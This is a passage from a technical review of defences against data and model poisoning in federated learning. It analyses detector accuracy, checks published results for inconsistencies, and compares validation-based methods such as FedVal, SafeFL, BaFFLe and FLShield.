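| Local outlier factor | 0.8780 | 12.2 | 51% | 16% |
| Robust covariance | 0.8193 | 18.1 | 28% | 24% |

Calling every client honest would give an accuracy of 0.75, so robust covariance is only about seven percentage points better than no detector. The one-class SVM is much better, with three errors that could be missed attackers (out of 25), flagged honest clients (out of 75), or a mixture. If each detector flagged exactly a quarter of the clients, it would miss as many attackers as it wrongly flagged honest clients, and the detection rates would be 94% for the one-class SVM, 78% for isolation forest, 76% for local outlier factor and 64% for robust covariance.

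These calculations assume that a quarter of the test examples were malicious, which is uncertain. An accuracy of 0.8877 has too many decimal places to come from one test on 100 clients, or even on 1,000. The figures must come from a larger set of examples, perhaps clients pooled over many rounds, or from an average over several tests.

Pooling the runs could change the comparison considerably. In a MID or END run, a quarter of the clients attack in three of the ten rounds, so only 7.5% of the metric vectors come from a client that is attacking at the time. If the test pooled equal numbers of FULL, MID and END runs and counted only vectors from clients attacking at the time as malicious, the malicious share would be about 13%, and a detector that never flagged anyone would score 0.867. Isolation forest and local outlier factor would barely beat that score, and robust covariance would fall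 below it.

The paper calls its method "a supervised approach" and states that the detectors trained on clients labelled honest or malicious, but none of the four algorithms needs labels. The description fits two possible uses of the labels. They may only have helped choose the settings, or they may have been used to select honest clients for the detectors to learn from. The second use would be novelty detection, which the one-class SVM was designed for, and could explain why the SVM came first by such a margin.

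For the final test, Mapakshi and colleagues repeated the experiments with detection enabled, so the detectors faced the attacks they had been fitted to, on the same data set and with the same share of malicious clients. The accuracy of 0.97 is therefore evidence that the detector recognises familiar attacks. It is unknown how the detector would handle a new attack, or a round with two attackers instead of 25. It is also unclear who could compute these metrics in a real system, since the paper does not specify what data they are computed from.

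### Label flipping with and without detection

Mapakshi and colleagues used the one-class SVM for the remaining experiments. The server rejected updates from the clients that the SVM flagged. Each cell below gives the global model's accuracy without detection, then with detection.

| Model | No attack | FULL | MID | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 0.8683 | 0.6187 → 0.7832 | 0.8529 → 0.8624 | 0.7446 → 0.8267 |
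| SVC | 0.8997 | 0.8707 → 0.8814 | 0.8997 → 0.8986 | 0.8710 → 0.8824 |
| MLP | 0.9459 | 0.9240 → 0.9269 | 0.9430 → 0.9363 | 0.9156 → 0.8607 |
| CNN | 0.9449 | 0.8805 → 0.9259 | 0.9391 → 0.9430 | 0.7556 → 0.8788 |
| RNN | 0.9198 | 0.9155 → 0.9017 | 0.9088 → 0.8373 | 0.9093 → 0.8373 |
| LSTM | 0.9720 | 0.9656 → 0.9524 | 0.9712 → 0.9708 | 0.9662 → 0.9534 |
| Random forest | 0.7770 | 0.7240 → 0.7393 | 0.7013 → 0.7394 | 0.6573 → 0.7083 |
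| XGBoost | 0.8525 | 0.7975 → 0.8360 | 0.8436 → 0.8447 | 0.7402 → 0.7763 |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 24 cases and fell in the other nine. The largest gains, 16 percentage points for MLR in the FULL scenario and 12 for the CNN in END, came where the attack had done the most damage.

The RNN and the LSTM did worse with detection in all three scenarios. Compared with no attack, the RNN in MID scored 1.1 percentage points lower under attack without detection and 8.3 points lower with detection. For the MLP in END, the drops were 3.0 and 8.5 points.

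False alarms are the most obvious explanation, but they may not be enough to account for losses this large. A server can usually reject some honest clients without much effect on the model if the clients' data are alike. The paper does not discuss these losses.

A run with the detector on and no attackers would show how much the detector alone harms performance. The tables of results with detection include a row without an attack, but it only repeats the figures from the tables without detection.

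### Model poisoning

The model-poisoning experiment follows *MPAF* (2022), which describes an attacker who adds fake clients to the system. They need no training data and know only the global models that the server sends them. In round $t$, each fake client sends the change

$$\lambda (w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model, $w'$ is the base model that the attacker wants it to imitate (here one with random weights), and $\lambda$ is the magnification.

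Suppose a quarter of the clients send this change, all clients count equally, and the honest clients return roughly $w_t$. The difference between the next global model and the base model is then

$$w_{t+1} - w' = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{4}\right)(w_t - w')$$

With $\lambda = 4$, the global model becomes the base model in one round. With $\lambda = 10$, the factor is −1.5, so the global model overshoots the base model and ends up 1.5 times as far from it on the other side. Three such rounds multiply the distance by about 3.4 and ten rounds by about 58, unless honest training pulls the model back.

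Growth of this kind may explain the MLP's extraordinary loss, which was 10.8 million after ten attacked rounds and 3,145 after three attacked rounds at the end. Its loss without an attack was 15.3. (Even that is far above the 2.3 that an evenly spread guess would score, so the neural networks' losses are probably sums over batches, not averages per image.)

The effect on accuracy was also much larger than with label flipping. Random forest and XGBoost are missing from the table because they have no learned weights to poison.

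| Model | No attack | FULL | MID | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 0.8683 | 0.6502 → 0.7919 | 0.6795 → 0.7919 | 0.5488 → 0.7918 |
| SVC | 0.8997 | 0.4355 → 0.7735 | 0.8997 → 0.8814 | 0.4575 → 0.7916 |
| MLP | 0.9459 | 0.7133 → 0.8134 | 0.8385 → 0.9268 | 0.7057 → 0.8323 |
| CNN | 0.9449 | 0.0980 → 0.8126 | 0.1145 → 0.9259 | 0.0951 → 0.8315 |
| RNN | 0.9198 | 0.1420 → 0.7914 | 0.1780 → 0.9017 | 0.1105 → 0.8097 |
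| LSTM | 0.9720 | 0.1427 → 0.8357 | 0.0892 → 0.9525 | 0.1525 → 0.8552 |

The CNN's accuracy of 0.0980 in FULL is exactly the score of a model that answers "0" for every image, because 980 of the 10,000 images in MNIST's test set are zeros. Weighted by class size, such a model's precision is $0.098 \times 0.098 = 0.0096$ and its F1 is 0.0175, which match the values in the paper.

Accuracy rose with detection in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception was the SVC in MID, which had recovered completely without detection and lost 1.8 percentage points with it. The accuracy of the CNN, RNN and LSTM rose from little better than guessing to between 0.79 and 0.95.

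Even so, the CNN was 13 points below its normal accuracy in FULL. If the server had rejected every attacker and kept most honest clients, the remaining clients should have trained a nearly normal model, so perhaps some attackers got through. One missed attacker can do noticeable damage if $\lambda$ is large enough. For example, if 75 honest clients and one attacker with $\lambda = 10$ remain, the attacker moves the global model 13% of the way to a random one.

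These are the experiment's strongest detection results, but the attack is undisguised. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) calls the fake-client attack the simplest of its kind and places it at one end of a spectrum of attacks by cost and impact. Detecting it is weak evidence that the same methods would detect an attacker who limits the magnification.

### The GAN attack

The GAN attack had little effect on the first six models. Its largest cost was 3.7 percentage points, for the CNN in MID, and detection changed their accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.8 points. The decision trees suffered more:

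| Model | No attack | FULL | MID | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.7770 | 0.5511 → 0.5447 | 0.5834 → 0.5292 | 0.6105 → 0.5914 |
| XGBoost | 0.8525 | 0.8325 → 0.8255 | 0.7107 → 0.7234 | 0.6251 → 0.8255 |

Detection raised XGBoost's accuracy by 20 points in the END scenario but lowered the random forest's accuracy in all three scenarios. Across all eight models, accuracy fell with detection in 13 of 24 cases.

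It is unclear how much of the damage the attack caused. Each client in this experiment has images of only seven of the ten digits, which could by itself make the global model worse. The paper uses the same no-attack figures for comparison here as for label flipping and model poisoning, but it describes the seven-digit split only for the GAN attack. If the no-attack models were trained on clients with all ten digits, the difference reflects the missing digits as well as the generated images.

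### Early and late attacks

The paper is mainly about attack timing, and concludes that attacks in later rounds do more harm, while models can recover from earlier ones. The label-flipping results support this. Without detection, label flipping lowered accuracy by an average of 6.0 percentage points in FULL, 1.5 in MID and 7.8 in END.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* reports similar results from longer experiments on colour photographs and clothing images. Training lasted 200 rounds. Five of the 50 clients took part in each round, and 10% of all clients were malicious. When the attackers relabelled one class as another only before round 75, the model's recall for the original class dropped but recovered quickly after they left. Attacking only from round 75 onwards could make the final model noticeably worse.

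The last round affected the final model most. When at least one client in that round was malicious, the model's recall for the attacked class was on average 12 percentage points lower on the photographs and 24 points lower on the clothing than when all were honest.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, attribute the recovery to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something else. In their account, honest training after the attack overwrites what the model learned from the false labels. They also found that an attacker can start too late, because poisoning usually takes several rounds to affect the global model. In some of their tests the damage then lasted for another 30 to 50 rounds. Those tests favoured the attacker, since each update the server received had a 60%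 to 90% chance of coming from a malicious client.

Three rounds were enough in the MNIST experiment, perhaps because each round was a much larger part of training. For example, the clients training the RNN made ten passes through their data per round, compared with one in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*.

END was worse than FULL for five of the eight models. The CNN, for example, scored 0.7556 in END and 0.8805 in FULL. Forgetting does not explain this, because FULL includes the same three attacked rounds at the end, plus seven more. Chance may be part of the reason, since the paper gives one figure per setting, without repeated runs or a margin of error.

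Recovery also depends on the attack and the model. After model poisoning in the middle rounds, the CNN, RNN and LSTM all finished below 0.18 accuracy, despite several honest rounds. If poisoning has made a network's weights very large, a few rounds of ordinary training may not repair them. For the random forest, label flipping did slightly more damage in MID than in FULL. Trees trained on false labels can stay in the ensemble after honest clients resume training.

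After each of the three attacks in MID, the SVC recovered fully, with the same accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and loss as without an attack. A linear SVC has one best solution for a given set of data, so this could happen if every round's training gets close to that solution wherever it starts.

The experiment has no scenario in which clients attack only in the first rounds. The statement that early attacks have little effect therefore rests on MID, where the attackers stopped with at least three rounds left.

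Late attacks may be easier to detect. Wei and colleagues observed that honest updates shrink towards zero as training converges, while updates from poisoned data stay larger. Client metrics could show a similar effect, since honest clients should differ less from one another once the global model is good. But Mapakshi and colleagues do not give the detector's accuracy by round.

### A pattern in the results with detection

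The precision and recall in the tables with detection follow an unusually regular pattern. In the FULL model-poisoning scenario, they almost exactly equal the figures without an attack multiplied by 0.86 for every model except MLR. For example, the CNN's precision and recall without an attack are 0.9452 and 0.9449. Multiplying them by 0.86 gives 0.8129 and 0.8126, and the paper lists 0.8128 and 0.8126.

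The same is true in the other scenarios, with different factors. The factors in the table below reproduce precision and recall to within 0.0001 in every case.

| Attack, with detection | MLR | SVC | MLP | CNN | RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning, FULL | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Model poisoning, MID | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Model poisoning, END | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
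| Label flipping, FULL | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Label flipping, MID | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Label flipping, END | 0.95 | 0.981 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.981 |
| GAN, all three scenarios | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With detection, the MLP, SVC and CNN all have 86% of their normal precision and recall under model poisoning in FULL. Separate training runs would be unlikely to give such similar ratios, because the models differ in design, some have 50 clients and others 100, and the attacks affect them very differently. Without detection, the same attack left the MLP with 75% of its normal accuracy, the SVC with 48% and the CNN with 10%.

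An attack also tends to change precision and recall by different proportions. Without detection, label flipping reduced MLR's precision to 83% of its normal value and its recall to 71%. With detection, both were at 90%.

As a result, some figures are identical under different attacks. With detection, the precision, recall and F1 of the SVC, MLP, CNN, RNN and LSTM after ten rounds of label flipping match, to four decimal places, those after three rounds of model poisoning in the middle of training.

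The losses show similar regularities. Under model poisoning with detection, the CNN's loss is 1.06 times its normal value in FULL, 1.33 times in MID and 1.15 times in END. The LSTM's ratios are the same, although its normal loss is 8.8 and the CNN's is 13.9.

There is another difference between the two sets of tables. When recall is averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, it must equal accuracy:

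$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \cdot \frac{TP_c}{n_c} = \frac{\sum_c TP_c}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of test images in class $c$, $TP_c$ is the number of those the model gets right, and $n$ is the total number of test images. Recall equals accuracy in every row without detection, but the two usually differ with detection. For example, recall is 0.7815 and accuracy is 0.7832 for MLR under label flipping in FULL.

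Averaging recall differently could cause such a mismatch, but it would not explain why accuracy is 0.0001 or 0.0002 below F1 in all 66 results with detection, across three attacks and eight models.

The paper does not explain these patterns, and the tables alone do not show how they arose. Until someone reproduces the results with detection, they cannot count as dozens of independent measurements. This applies to the improvements, including the CNN's rise from 0.0980 to 0.8126, and to the cases where detection made accuracy worse. The results without detection do not follow these patterns, and the detector accuracies are a separate set of figures.

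A code repository under Mapakshi's name, federated-ml, has the same abstract as the master's project and would be a natural starting point for rerunning the experiment. No correction or independent replication appears to have been published. In June 2026, the bibliographic database EconPapers listed no citations of the chapter by Mapakshi and colleagues.

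## Detectors that test client models on validation data

Testing the clients' models on the server's own labelled data avoids FL-LTD's dependence on reported losses, but the server still needs a threshold above which a loss is too high.

### Removing the clients with the highest loss

The simplest rule is to rank the clients' models by their loss on the server's data and exclude those with the highest loss. Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong proposed this in 2020 as loss-function-based rejection (LFR). In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) count it among the stronger defences but object that someone has to tell the server how many clients to remove.

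The number of clients to remove each round is hard to choose even if the server knows how many are malicious overall. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random for each round. On average two of the ten are malicious, but in about 2.5% of rounds five or more are. Even with a perfect ranking, a server that always removes four clients will remove two honest ones in an average round. Over 200 rounds, it will also let at least one attacker through in about five.

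Valadi and colleagues had LFR remove 40% of the clients in every round of their tests. One test used 30 clients per round, three (10%) of them malicious. LFR therefore removed 12 clients per round, including at least nine of the 27 honest ones, a false-positive rate of at least 33%.

### FedVal's argument for clients with unusual data

Valadi and colleagues worry most about which honest clients a server removes. In their example, a round has four clients and three classes. Two clients have no data for the third class, one has such data but does slightly worse on the other two classes, and the fourth is malicious. A defence that selects similar models will favour the two clients that lack the class. Plain averaging may also lose what the third client learned about that class, because the others outnumber it.

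FedVal gives each client a score based on its loss for every class, and uses the scores as weights in the average. For client $d$ and $K$ classes, the score is

$$S_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \max\left\{1, \left(\frac{\bar{L}_k}{\bar{L}}\right)^{s_2}\right\} \cdot \frac{s_1(\bar{L}_k - L_{k,d})}{\text{MAD}_k} + C s_1 \right)$$

Here $L_{k,d}$ is the client's loss on class $k$, $\bar{L}_k$ is the average loss on that class over all clients, and $\bar{L}$ is the average over all classes. $\text{MAD}_k$ is the mean absolute deviation, the typical distance from the average. A client gains points if it does better than average on a class. The factor with the maximum multiplies the points gained or lost on classes that are hard for the clients. The constant $Cs_1$ gives an average client a positive score.

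The table puts invented losses into the four-client example, with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $C$ all equal to 3, the starting values in the paper.

| Client | Loss, class 1 | Loss, class 2 | Loss, class 3 | Score | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No class 3 data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 23.3 | 22% |
| No class 3 data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 23.3 | 22% |
| Has class 3 data | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 54.5 | 50% |
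| Malicious | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 6% |

The client with the rare class gets half of the total weight. Its loss on class 3 is two mean absolute deviations below average, and because class 3 is hard, the formula multiplies this advantage by about four.

According to Valadi and colleagues, FedVal can give the malicious client in such a round a weight of zero, but in this example the client keeps 6%, because attackers also increase the mean absolute deviation that the formula divides by. If a share $f$ of the clients are attackers with the same high loss, and every honest client does better than average, the attackers are exactly $1/(2f)$ mean absolute deviations from the average, however bad their models are. The constant $C = 3$ offsets three deviations, so the attackers' score on a class of ordinary difficulty falls below zero only if they make up less than one sixth of the clients. This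 calculation takes the deviation across clients, but the formula printed in the paper sums deviations over validation examples and divides by the number of clients, so the actual program may behave differently.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, FEMNIST with 3,597 writers as clients, and ACSIncome, a set of American census records. In the untargeted attack, malicious clients changed their models in the direction that increases the loss. In the targeted attack, they relabelled horses as deer. When 10% or 20% of clients made the targeted attack, FedVal and LFR both gave almost full protection. Training still worked with FedVal when 80% of clients were malicious, while the competing methods failed at 40%. Valadi and colleagues report the accuracy of the global model but no detection or false-positive rates, which would be hard to define for a method that assigns weights.

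FedVal was strongest on non-IID data. In one test without attackers, 70% of the clients had no examples of two CIFAR-10 classes, and most methods had an accuracy near zero on those classes. FedVal learned them, and LFR did to some extent, because clients with all ten classes have a lower loss on balanced validation data. On FEMNIST, where lowercase letters are rare, accuracy on those letters was 53% with FedVal and 32% with plain averaging. FedVal also did better than LFR on FEMNIST overall, but the comparison favours FedVal because its validation data had equal numbers of each character, like the test data, whereas LFR's had the same uneven mix as the training data.

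The method needs little validation data. On CIFAR-10, one example per class was enough against the untargeted attack, and 75 examples in total were enough against the relabelling of horses. Valadi and colleagues recommend about ten examples per class. With 100 clients and ten classes, the server would make 10,000 predictions per round, which takes little computation.

Because the score depends on averages, one extremely bad model can make other attackers' models look good. The average-error cutoff of Li and colleagues has the same weakness. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the server should cap it, although Valadi and colleagues consider the problem mostly irrelevant for classification because they believe classification losses are inherently limited.

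### SafeFL makes its own validation data

FedVal assumes that the server has labelled examples of every class. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, try to avoid the need for them with SafeFL, a system that creates artificial examples from the history of the global model.

For the first 25 rounds or so, the server groups the clients' models by their weights, averages only the largest group, and stores the resulting global models $w^1, w^2, \dots$ It then creates 100 synthetic examples, each with input features $X$ and a label $Y$. To improve them, it picks a stored model $w^\alpha$ at random, trains it on the synthetic examples for $\Delta = 15$ steps, and compares the result $\hat{w}$ with the model that the clients had produced 15 rounds later. It adjusts the features and labels to reduce the difference:

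$$\min_{X,Y} \lVert \hat{w} - w^{\alpha+\Delta} \rVert^2$$

The server repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times, depending on the data set. The examples can look different from the clients' images, as long as they move a model in roughly the same direction as the clients' real data did. Honest models then have a lower loss on the examples than malicious ones.

The server creates the examples once and uses them in all later rounds. Their quality therefore depends on the early rounds, when the server has no validation data and relies on honest clients forming the largest group. If attackers form the largest group instead, they help shape the data the server later uses to evaluate them.

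SafeFL has two versions. SafeFL-ML accepts a client if its loss on the synthetic examples is no higher than the median, and gives more weight to accepted clients with a lower loss. SafeFL-CL clusters the losses and accepts only the clients in the largest cluster.

### A median rule removes half of the clients

SafeFL-ML flags clients whose loss is above the median, which is about half of them. With 25 attackers among 100 clients, it flags 50 clients, so at least 25 of the 75 honest ones are flagged even if every attacker has a higher loss than every honest client. The false-positive rate is therefore at least 33%. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of attackers and compares the best possible accuracy with the figures that Dou and colleagues report for three attacks on CIFAR-10.

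| Attackers among 100 clients | Fewest honest clients flagged | Lowest possible false-positive rate | Highest possible accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 40 | 44% | 0.60 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| 25 | 25 | 33% | 0.75 | not tested |
| 30 | 20 | 29% | 0.80 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| 40 | 10 | 17% | 0.90 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

Every reported figure is higher than the rule allows. Only 25 of the 1,500 rounds come before the rule takes effect, too few to explain this. Dou and colleagues themselves write that SafeFL-ML marks half of the clients as suspicious in each round, and give this as their reason for developing SafeFL-CL. The experiments must have used a different rule or definition of accuracy from the one in the paper.

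SafeFL-CL can in principle accept every client in a round that has no malicious ones. Its results come from MNIST, FEMNIST, CIFAR-10, and two larger collections of photographs, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The experiments used 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious. The main tests covered six attacks, including magnified updates, backdoors, attacks that combine the aims of these two, and an adaptive attack.

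The main results table appears to have its false-positive and missed-attacker columns swapped. In one row, a competing detector has an accuracy of 0.70, a false-positive rate of 1.00 and no missed attackers. But 70 of every 100 clients were honest, so flagging all of them would have given an accuracy of 0.30. If the columns are switched back, the numbers agree, and SafeFL-CL detected 90% to 100% of attackers and wrongly flagged 0% to 9% of honest clients. Under the adaptive attack, it detected at least 97% of attackers and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of honest clients. Without any attack, it flagged at most 2% of clients.

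These results are very good, but they come from the same experiments as the impossible figures for SafeFL-ML, so they need independent confirmation. They also depend on the algorithm used to cluster the losses. With another standard algorithm, accuracy against one attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.00 to 0.70, which is what a detector that never flags anyone would score when 30% of clients are malicious.

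For non-IID data, Dou and colleagues assign each training image to the group of clients matching its class with probability $q$ and otherwise to one of the other groups. They describe $q = 0.1$ as extremely uneven, but with ten classes it sends every class to every group equally often, so the data are IID by their own definition. In a better test, each client had only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. SafeFL-CL's accuracy was still 0.92 to 0.99 across the six attacks, and was lowest for the adaptive attack.

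### Splitting the losses into two groups

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* returns to real validation data and uses a simpler rule. The server calculates each client model's loss on this data and splits the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. The clustering starts with the lowest and highest losses as the two centres and assigns each client to the nearer one. The server then averages the models in the low-loss group and ignores the rest, so the method doesn't require an estimate of the number of attackers.

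The paper supports this with a short argument for the case in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Suppose the loss on the server's data is never more than $\delta$ away from the true loss. The lowest measured loss cannot be higher than the average measured loss of the honest clients. Allowing for an error of $\delta$ on each side gives

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_t} f(x^{(i)}_{t+1}) + 2\delta$$

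where $f$ is the true loss, $x_{t+1}$ the new global model, $x^{(i)}_{t+1}$ the model from client $i$, and $\mathcal{N}_t$ the set of $N_t$ honest clients. The number of attackers does not appear, so one honest client is enough. But the bound concerns only the overall loss. If a backdoored model has the lowest loss, the server will choose it and still satisfy the bound.

The experiments used ten clients, five of them malicious, with attacks starting in round 15 of 50. Malicious clients flipped their labels, reversed the signs of their updates or added noise. The table shows the global model's average accuracy on MNIST. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one. In this test, it was given the number of attackers.

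| Method | No attack | Label flipping | Reversed signs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.4% | 36.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Loss-based clustering | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

When label-flipping attackers all relabel their data in the same way, their updates can resemble one another more than the honest updates do, and Multi-Krum then keeps the malicious updates. Testing the models on validation data can prevent this error by showing which group performs badly. On CIFAR-10, though, Multi-Krum did as well as loss-based clustering against all three attacks.

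The experiment did not report detection or false-positive rates, and clean rounds could produce many false alarms. If ten honest clients have losses of 0.20, 0.21 and so on up to 0.29, 2-means clustering puts five in each group and the server ignores half of them. Ignoring them does little harm when all clients have similar data, as in this experiment, which did not include non-IID data. Clustering can also miss attackers when one loss is extreme. As with min-max scaling, an attacker with a loss of 1000 can hide another with a loss of 3, which is then grouped with the honest clients. The experiment assumed that attackers do not coordinate in this way.

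### BaFFLe asks other clients about the global model

Clients collectively have far more labelled data than the server, and their data is more varied. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses this data to check the global model for backdoors. After each round, the server sends the new global model and earlier models it has accepted to ten randomly chosen clients, called validators. Each validator tests all the models on its own data and votes to accept or reject the new one. If at least $q$ validators vote to reject it, the server discards it and returns to the previous model.

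BaFFLe can therefore detect that a round produced a poisoned model, but it cannot identify which clients were responsible.

A validator calculates two error rates per class, both as shares of all the images in its data set. For the digit 4, the first counts fours that the model misclassified, and the second counts other digits that it classified as fours. These counts are the false negatives and false positives used to calculate recall and precision. The validator records how much each rate changed from one global model to the next. Suppose it has 100 images and the only errors are fours mistaken for nines, one by the old model and six by the new one. The first error rate for fours and the second for nines both rise from 0.01 to 0.06. With ten digits, each change of model gives a list of 20 numbers.

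The validator uses the local outlier factor to compare the newest list with those from earlier rounds, and votes against the model if the factor is higher than its recent average. This handles missing classes better than comparing clients does, because a validator without any fours finds zero errors on fours for every model, so the change is zero and doesn't look unusual.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,550 clients. Ten clients trained in each round, and the data were moderately non-IID. A single attacker used a magnified update to replace the global model. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and on FEMNIST the attacker relabelled one class. No validator had examples of the backdoor.

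The results depend heavily on how many earlier changes the validators consider. These figures are for votes by clients alone, with five votes needed for rejection and the server holding 10% of the CIFAR-10 data and 1% of the FEMNIST data:

| Earlier changes considered | Poisoned models rejected, CIFAR-10 | Clean models rejected, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned models rejected, FEMNIST | Clean models rejected, FEMNIST |
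|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The headline result of 100% detection with fewer than 5% false positives comes from the middle row. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results, and they measured each detection rate on at most 15 poisoned models. Someone using BaFFLe on a new task would have to find the right number without knowing which models were poisoned.

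Using several validators reduced false alarms. When the server checked models alone with its small data set, it rejected 11% to 19% of the clean CIFAR-10 models at the same setting, compared with 2% to 3% with ten validators. If each validator wrongly rejected clean models 15% of the time, independently of the others, five or more of the ten would be wrong together in only 1% of rounds. The actual rate was higher, probably because a model that looks odd to one validator is more likely to look odd to others.

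In a separate test, the attacker knew the method and adjusted its model to pass the check on its own data. The server alone missed up to a third of these attacks, the validating clients alone missed up to 11%, and the two together missed none. The attacker could not see the validating clients' data, so it did not know what its model had to get right to pass their check.

Rejecting a whole round also discards the honest clients' work. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that attackers could poison every round and stop training. With 25 attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, only about 5% of rounds would contain no attacker. BaFFLe suits occasional attacks by a few clients much better than it suits the setting Mapakshi and colleagues studied.

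It also increases communication. A validator that considers 20 earlier changes needs 22 models (the new one and 21 earlier ones), while a client in training needs only one.

### Dishonest validators

A malicious validator can approve a poisoned model or complain about a clean one. BaFFLe limits the damage through the number of votes $q$ needed for rejection. If $n_M$ of $n$ validators are dishonest, and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge correctly, then $q$ has to satisfy

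$$n_M + (1-\rho)(n - n_M) < q \le \rho(n - n_M)$$

The left side is the number of validators who might wrongly vote to reject a clean model, and the right side is the number who will correctly vote to reject a poisoned one. With ten validators, two of them dishonest, and $\rho = 0.8$, the limits are 3.6 and 6.4, so $q$ can be 4, 5 or 6. With three dishonest validators and $\rho = 0.7$, the limits are 5.1 and 4.9, and no value of $q$ protects against both kinds of mistake. Non-IID data make this worse because honest validators with few relevant examples lower $\rho$.

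FLShield evaluates the clients' contributions instead of only the finished global model. The server mixes several clients' updates into what Kabir and colleagues call representative models. It sends these to validators instead of individual models, which validators might use to reconstruct a client's training data. In one version, the server groups similar updates and averages each group. In the other, it makes one representative model per client by adding a weighted average of updates that point in a similar direction to that client's own update. Updates that point the opposite way get zero weight.

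For each class, a validator reports how much the representative model lowers the loss compared with the previous global model. Suppose a model lowers the loss by 0.05 on nine of the ten digits but raises it by 1.2 on the digit 4. Its average reduction in loss is −0.075, but its reduction on the worst class is −1.2. The server averages the validators' reports, ranks the models by their result on their worst class, and keeps the top half. Good results on other classes therefore cannot offset the damage from a targeted attack on one class.

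Before it does this, the server looks for outliers among the reports using the elliptic envelope, also called the robust covariance detector. The more a false report shifts the average, the easier it is to detect. Suppose a model's true effect on fours is −1.0 and three of ten validators lie about it. To raise the average to zero, each would have to report about +2.3, far from the honest reports. If they report −0.8 instead, they are hard to detect, but the average rises only to −0.94.

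This works only if honest validators largely agree. Kabir and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST with ten groups of clients, each with half of its data from one class. Reports from the same group differed by 0.0126 on average, and reports from different groups by 0.0128. Calculating the effect separately for each class removes most of the influence of a validator's class mix. A validator with too few examples of a class leaves that entry blank instead of recording a zero, and the server estimates it from the other reports. But every client in the Fashion-MNIST test had some data from every class. If each client had data from only two of the ten classes, eight entries would be blank and the server would be comparing mostly its own estimates.

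The length of the reports could also be a difficulty, because a report on ten models and ten classes has 100 numbers, and robust covariance needs many more than 100 reports to be reliable. Kabir and colleagues found that other robust detectors worked equally well, but that defence-aware attacks succeeded without the outlier check.

FLShield was tested with 40% malicious clients. The table shows the global model's recall for the class that attackers relabelled. EMNIST contains handwritten characters and LOAN contains loan records. "Perfect removal" means that the server removed every poisoned update and no others.

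| Data set | No defence | FLShield with groups | FLShield with one model per client | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 36.9% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| EMNIST | 64.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| LOAN | 47.6% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |

FLShield performed about as well as perfect removal in every case and occasionally better, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to it also removing honest updates that generalise poorly. Against a backdoor that several clients planted together, it lowered the backdoor's success rate from 56% to between 3% and 5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 66% to under 2% on CIFAR-10. It also came close to perfect removal on two kinds of non-IID Fashion-MNIST data.

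These figures describe the global model and don't rule out many false alarms. The version with one model per client keeps half of the clients, like a median rule. With 40% attackers, it has to remove at least 10 of every 60 honest clients, or 17%, and with 25% attackers, at least a third. This may not affect accuracy much when clients have similar data, but a client with a rare class could be among those removed.

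Kabir and colleagues also tested FLShield against malicious validators that tailored their reports to its defense, assuming that these validators could estimate what honest ones would report. The attacks had limited success. In the worst case, a backdoor test with the group version of FLShield, the detection rate and the share of honest updates kept each fell by 10%.

### When the server cannot see individual models

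Secure aggregation prevents FedVal, SafeFL and loss-based clustering from working as described. In a simple version, two clients agree on a random number for each weight. One client adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. If the values are 0.5 and 0.9 and the random number is 7.3, the server receives 7.8 and −6.4. The sum is still 1.4, but a model built from either client's numbers would make meaningless predictions. The server also cannot recover the individual models from their average, because many combinations of good and bad models have the same average.

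BaFFLe avoids the conflict because it tests only the average of all the models in a round. Adding noise to the updates, another common way to protect privacy, also allows testing, because the server still receives a separate, slightly inaccurate model from each client. In some of their tests, Valadi and colleagues limited the size of the updates and added noise to them, and FedVal still defended the global model. But noise protects clients from a curious server less than hiding the individual models completely does, unless the noise is large enough to hurt accuracy.

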